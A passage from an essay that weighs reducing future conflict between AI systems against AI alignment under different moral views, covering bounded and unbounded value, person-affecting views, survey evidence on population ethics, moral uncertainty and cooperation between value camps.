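The earlier example of a civilization with 1,000 galaxies, where good things can add at most 10 units of value, shows how much these details matter. If each bad galaxy cancels one good galaxy before the limit applies, executed threats could fill 495 galaxies without any loss, because the other 505 would leave a surplus of 10. Someone with this view has little reason to worry about threats. If each bad galaxy cancels 100 good ones, nine bad galaxies still cause no loss, but ten make the future worse than an empty one.

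If goods and bads count separately, with limits of plus 10 and minus 10, ten galaxies of executed threats bring the total to zero, and so does a misaligned AI that fills space with steel cubes. Each outcome loses 10 units, so reducing conflict ranks above alignment whenever threats on that scale are more likely than misalignment.

Without a lower limit on value, the case for reducing conflict is much stronger. If threats fill 100 galaxies, the future is worth −90. That is a loss of 100 units, compared with 10 from misalignment, so reducing conflict would take priority even if conflict were only a fifth as likely as misalignment. This view is downside-focused in practice, though people who hold it may not consider themselves suffering-focused, because bad things keep subtracting value long after good things have stopped adding it.

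A hundred galaxies out of 1,000 would be a very large share to use for carrying out threats, but the share large enough to matter shrinks as the civilization grows. On views that count goods and bads separately, even a tiny share can therefore matter, so the usual reasons for expecting threats to use few resources are less reassuring.

Such small shares also make every other source of suffering important. If cruelty or the use of workers who suffer has already pushed the future's value to its lower limit, preventing threats doesn't improve it. If there is no lower limit, the largest source of suffering matters most, and that may not be conflict. These views therefore strongly support preventing bad outcomes in general, but they favor reducing conflict over alignment work only if conflict causes a large share of those outcomes and alignment wouldn't prevent them anyway.

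For people like Ana, who accept no upper limit on value, the main obstacle to a mostly-great future is other groups' use of resources rather than threats. If each additional galaxy is as valuable as the last, she loses out whenever another group uses one for something she doesn't value, even if everyone is peaceful. Trade can help when the same resources serve both groups. For example, people who want bliss and people who want wisdom could create beings who have both. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely to work well when each group wants as much as possible of something very specific from each unit of resources. If society could prevent destructive threats, they expect that trade would bring about a mostly-great future on every view except unlimited ones of this kind.

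They conclude that most of the views they considered are sensitive to executed threats. Since people should be very unsure which view is correct, they recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. This supports more than a token effort, but they compare moral views rather than causes and never weigh threats against misalignment. If threats' true share of resources is close to zero, a person with Ana's values has almost nothing to prevent.

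#### Futures worse than nothing

Some critics think Forethought's *Better Futures* series pays too little attention to futures with negative value. In part of the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one, so the result can't be negative. Yet the future could be worse than nothing if humanity made moral errors such as spreading suffering wildlife, giving no consideration to digital minds, or punishing wrongdoers excessively. In such a future, giving humanity more power could do harm.

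Moorhouse and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused on how to make good futures better. They don't think negative futures are very unlikely or unworthy of attention, and the Forethought essay on bargaining warns that threats could make some futures worse than extinction.

This explains the omission, but it doesn't make the model suitable for judging conflict. In an earlier example, executed threats lowered the value of the future from 1 to −9. A model that can't go below zero would include only a tenth of that loss. Anyone who used it to choose between causes would underrate conflict, most of all the worst conflicts.

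### People who see little value in creating happy lives

On a person-affecting view, only the effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so most of the good that misalignment would destroy doesn't count. Misalignment could still be a catastrophe on this view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion early deaths, which matter even to someone who sees no value in creating happy people.

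On this view, a war between AI systems matters mainly if it happens soon enough to hurt people alive today. Wars between distant civilizations millions of years from now would hardly matter. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that an AI war does, alignment is ten times as important. Someone who prioritizes reducing conflict has to think that an early war is more likely than a misaligned takeover, or that people alive today would suffer something much worse than death in such a war.

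She might also accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. A 10% chance of 8 billion early deaths is 800 million expected deaths. A 0.1% chance that conflict creates a trillion miserable lives is a billion expected miserable lives. If she considers an early death and a miserable life equally bad, the risk from conflict is slightly worse. But the Asymmetry already gives priority to suffering, so this comparison does little to show that conflict matters without such a priority.

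#### What most people seem to think

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Magnus Vinding argues that common intuitions about population ethics favour preventing terrible futures over creating wonderful ones. He relies mainly on *Population ethical intuitions*, in which Caviola et al. (2022) asked Americans about pairs of imaginary civilizations. Each civilization would last for millions of years, and the two in a pair differed only in size: 1,000 or 10,000 people; 1 million or 10 million; 1 billion or 10 billion. Participants rated how strongly they preferred the larger population if everyone was happy, and the smaller one if everyone was unhappy.

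Respondents generally preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000. This preference weakened as the numbers grew, and they preferred a billion happy people to 10 billion. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilization was 1.5 million. By contrast, their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers grew. These preferences resemble the view that the value of good things has an upper limit but the badness of bad things doesn't, which some philosophers have found attractive. Derek Parfit considered a version of this view but rejected it because of its implications.

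Vinding also cites smaller pieces of evidence. In a 2017 Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people, about a third ranked minimizing suffering as the most important aim for a future civilization. In another survey, of 99 people, around 45% said no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. In a pilot study, 172 participants on average wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. Vinding infers that truly representative governments would care more about preventing vast miserable populations than about creating vast happy ones. He doesn't claim that popularity makes this priority right.

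The evidence has several weaknesses. As Vinding acknowledges, the researchers didn't ask about populations on the scale of a galaxy. Worries about overcrowding may have affected the answers, even though the researchers told participants that the civilizations had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. A minority with very high answers could have produced the average of 100 to 1. Even if we treat that average as a moral weight, 100 is just below the weight needed to put conflict first in the four-future model.

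Other results from the same research point the other way. *Population ethical intuitions* reports that participants thought it was good to create new happy people, and that prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with better total welfare. Participants also judged that adding suffering people to a miserable world improved it if the average rose, a view few people would defend after thinking about it. In *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the study's authors warns against simply accepting such reactions or basing policy on them, because most people have never considered these questions, their answers depend on the wording, and they tend to revise them after more careful reasoning.

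These objections don't remove the pattern entirely. Ordinary people probably care less about filling galaxies with happiness than about preventing galaxies of misery. If good things matter less and less as they accumulate, misalignment also destroys less value than Ana believes, because much of that value comes from the enormous scale of a good future. But a misaligned AI killing everyone would be terrible by common-sense standards too, and most people can imagine it far more easily than an executed threat. Vinding's argument therefore supports some effort to prevent worst cases, including those that conflict would cause, but it doesn't give ordinary people a reason to rank reducing conflict above alignment.

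### People who are unsure which view is right

Someone who can't decide between these views might look for work that all of them support, and reducing s-risks seems to qualify. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery with some terrible outcomes, which appeals only to people who like the odds, and compares reducing s-risks to improving the tickets we already hold. People with virtually any view can welcome that improvement if nothing else changes. This includes people whose views are based on duties or virtues, since they too value preventing disasters that leave huge numbers of people very badly off.

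People can agree that reducing conflict is good but disagree about how good it is. In the four-future model, removing all conflict is an improvement at every moral weight, but by Ana's values, removing misalignment is a far larger one. If she has some doubts about her values, she may still be drawn to conflict work as the safer choice, though she would give up a great deal for that safety. Because conflict work is good at every moral weight, there is reason to do some of it, but this isn't enough to rank it first.

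She could instead multiply each view's estimate of a project's value by her credence, the probability she gives that view, and add the results. Say she has 90% credence in weighing good and bad equally and 10% in giving bad a weight of 1,000. On the model's figures, removing misalignment is then worth about 34 and removing conflict about 30. If her credence in the suffering-focused view rises to 11%, removing conflict is worth more. The more extreme the view, the less credence it needs to change the ranking. With a weight of 10,000, just over 1% is enough, and if no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering on that view, any credence above zero is enough.

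This result depends on the units. The calculation assumes that a unit of good matters equally on both views, so the suffering-focused view treats bad things as a thousand times more important than Ana does. We could instead assume that a unit of bad matters equally on both views and that the suffering-focused view treats good things as a thousandth as important. With the same credences of 90% and 10%, alignment beats reducing conflict by about 44 to 0.7. Both assumptions describe the same two moral views, and it is hard to see what would make one assumption correct rather than the other. A small credence in an extreme view is therefore a poor reason to prioritize reducing conflict over alignment.

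Scale can also give one kind of view too much influence. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that as more lives are at stake, calculations of expected moral value increasingly favour what total and critical-level views recommend. A total view adds up everyone's well-being, and a critical-level view counts a new life as good only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. Both can determine the choice even for someone who thinks they are probably false. Views that limit how much value good things can add have comparatively little influence over how much good to create. If such a view doesn't also limit how much value bad things can subtract, it can still have a great deal of influence over how to treat bad outcomes, because the losses it counts keep growing. The result doesn't settle how heavily to weigh suffering against happiness, which is what Ana and Ben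 disagree about.

A simpler approach is to divide effort according to credence. Someone with 90% credence in Ana's view and 10% in a strongly suffering-focused one could spend nine years on alignment and one on reducing conflict. This avoids the problem of units and keeps an extreme view from dominating the decision. But it ignores how much is at stake on each view, which is hard to justify if conflict is an emergency on one view and a minor problem on the other. Still, it shows how someone can take the case for reducing conflict seriously without making it their main priority.

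#### Whether survival should come first

Another way to handle uncertainty is to leave the decision to people who know more. If humanity survives, our descendants may understand ethics better and have a clearer idea of what settling space would be like, and they could still decide against it. They would not have that choice if humanity went extinct, which seems to be a reason to prevent extinction first and deal with moral disagreements later.

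Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument but think it has limited force. To refrain from settling space, our descendants would have to judge the matter better than we can, resist strong economic incentives to expand, and coordinate well enough that no group set out on its own. People that careful would probably settle it reasonably well. Most of the harm comes from futures that indifferent or malicious agents control, and those agents wouldn't hold back from expanding.

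Their invented numbers illustrate the problem. A future controlled by indifferent agents is worth −100 on a view that focuses on bad outcomes and −5 on a more balanced view. A future controlled by good agents is worth −10 and 100, respectively. Only good agents would use the freedom to change course, so it raises only the −10, to zero. If all four cases are equally likely, the average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, but nearly all of the potential harm remains.

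The argument also applies to outcomes other than extinction. A misaligned AI that takes control removes our descendants' choice, and so does a war that leaves the world under a regime nobody can change, or an AI system bound to carry out threats forever. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason to prevent both misalignment and conflicts that would cause lock-in. This consideration probably favours alignment, since a misaligned takeover would end human control almost by definition, while many wars would not. It gives little reason to worry about wars from which civilization would recover.

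### What the camps can do together

Ana and Ben can agree on a plan without agreeing on a ranking. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, notes that people who want to prevent extinction and people who want to prevent worst-case outcomes have sometimes clashed over the value of reducing extinction risk alone. He thinks both groups still share an interest in improving the long-term future if civilization survives.

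In practice, people focused on preventing extreme suffering and people focused on preventing extinction can work on causes of harm that worry both groups. Ajantaival compares this to health advice. Doctors recommend exercise and a good diet to nearly everyone, without first working out which disease each person would otherwise get. Fanaticism, vengeful leaders, poor coordination and escalating conflicts might similarly raise the risk of both extinction and extreme suffering. They may also be much more dangerous in combination. For example, a vengeful leader has fewer chances to do harm in a peaceful, well-coordinated world than in an arms race.

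This gives Ana a reason, independent of moral weights, to support some conflict work. If a measure that makes AI systems less spiteful also makes a misaligned takeover less likely, she can value it for that reason alone. But she would then value it partly as alignment work, so it doesn't change her view of how important conflict is. The shared causes also account for only part of the problem. A project to design surrogate goals may do a lot to reduce the harm from executed threats but almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

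Cooperation can go further if each side is willing to do things for the other's sake. *Effective altruism and free riding* describes how people with different values could all do better by supporting a joint portfolio of projects than by spending their resources independently. Suppose Ana's favourite project is worth 10 to her and 1 to Ben, Ben's is worth 10 to him and 1 to her, and a third project is worth 8 to each of them. Each gets 11 if they both work on their own favourites, but 16 if they both work on the third project.

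But Ana does even better if Ben works on the shared project while she returns to her own. She then gets 18, and he gets only 9. Ben is tempted to do the same. To avoid ending up with 11 each, they need enough trust or a way to check on each other. Researchers hope to solve the same kind of problem for AI systems, where more is at stake than a few research budgets.

Gloor also favours a portfolio that accounts for both moral uncertainty and cooperation between value systems. Alignment is an obvious candidate, since he thinks it is probably good on downside-focused views too. Ben could support alignment in general, and in return Ana could prefer methods that fail safely, even if they take a little longer, and set aside some funding for research on threats. She could do this without thinking that conflict is more important than alignment. She would be doing it partly because Ben cares about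 reducing conflict, and would have less reason to if he had nothing to offer.

Some people would go further and cooperate even with those who can offer them nothing. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers the idea that in a very large universe, our choices are evidence about what similar agents far away will choose. If we give some weight to other values, perhaps agents with those values give some weight to ours. The essay suggests that this should make someone who wants to promote a single value system somewhat more inclusive. Ana may then give a little more to preventing suffering, and Ben a little more to creating happiness. But the argument relies on a disputed account of rational choice, and such small shifts won't change either ranking much.

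Any negotiated portfolio will mostly reflect the values of those who contribute money or labour. Animals and future generations can't bargain, so the victims of a future AI war would have a say only through people alive today who care about them.
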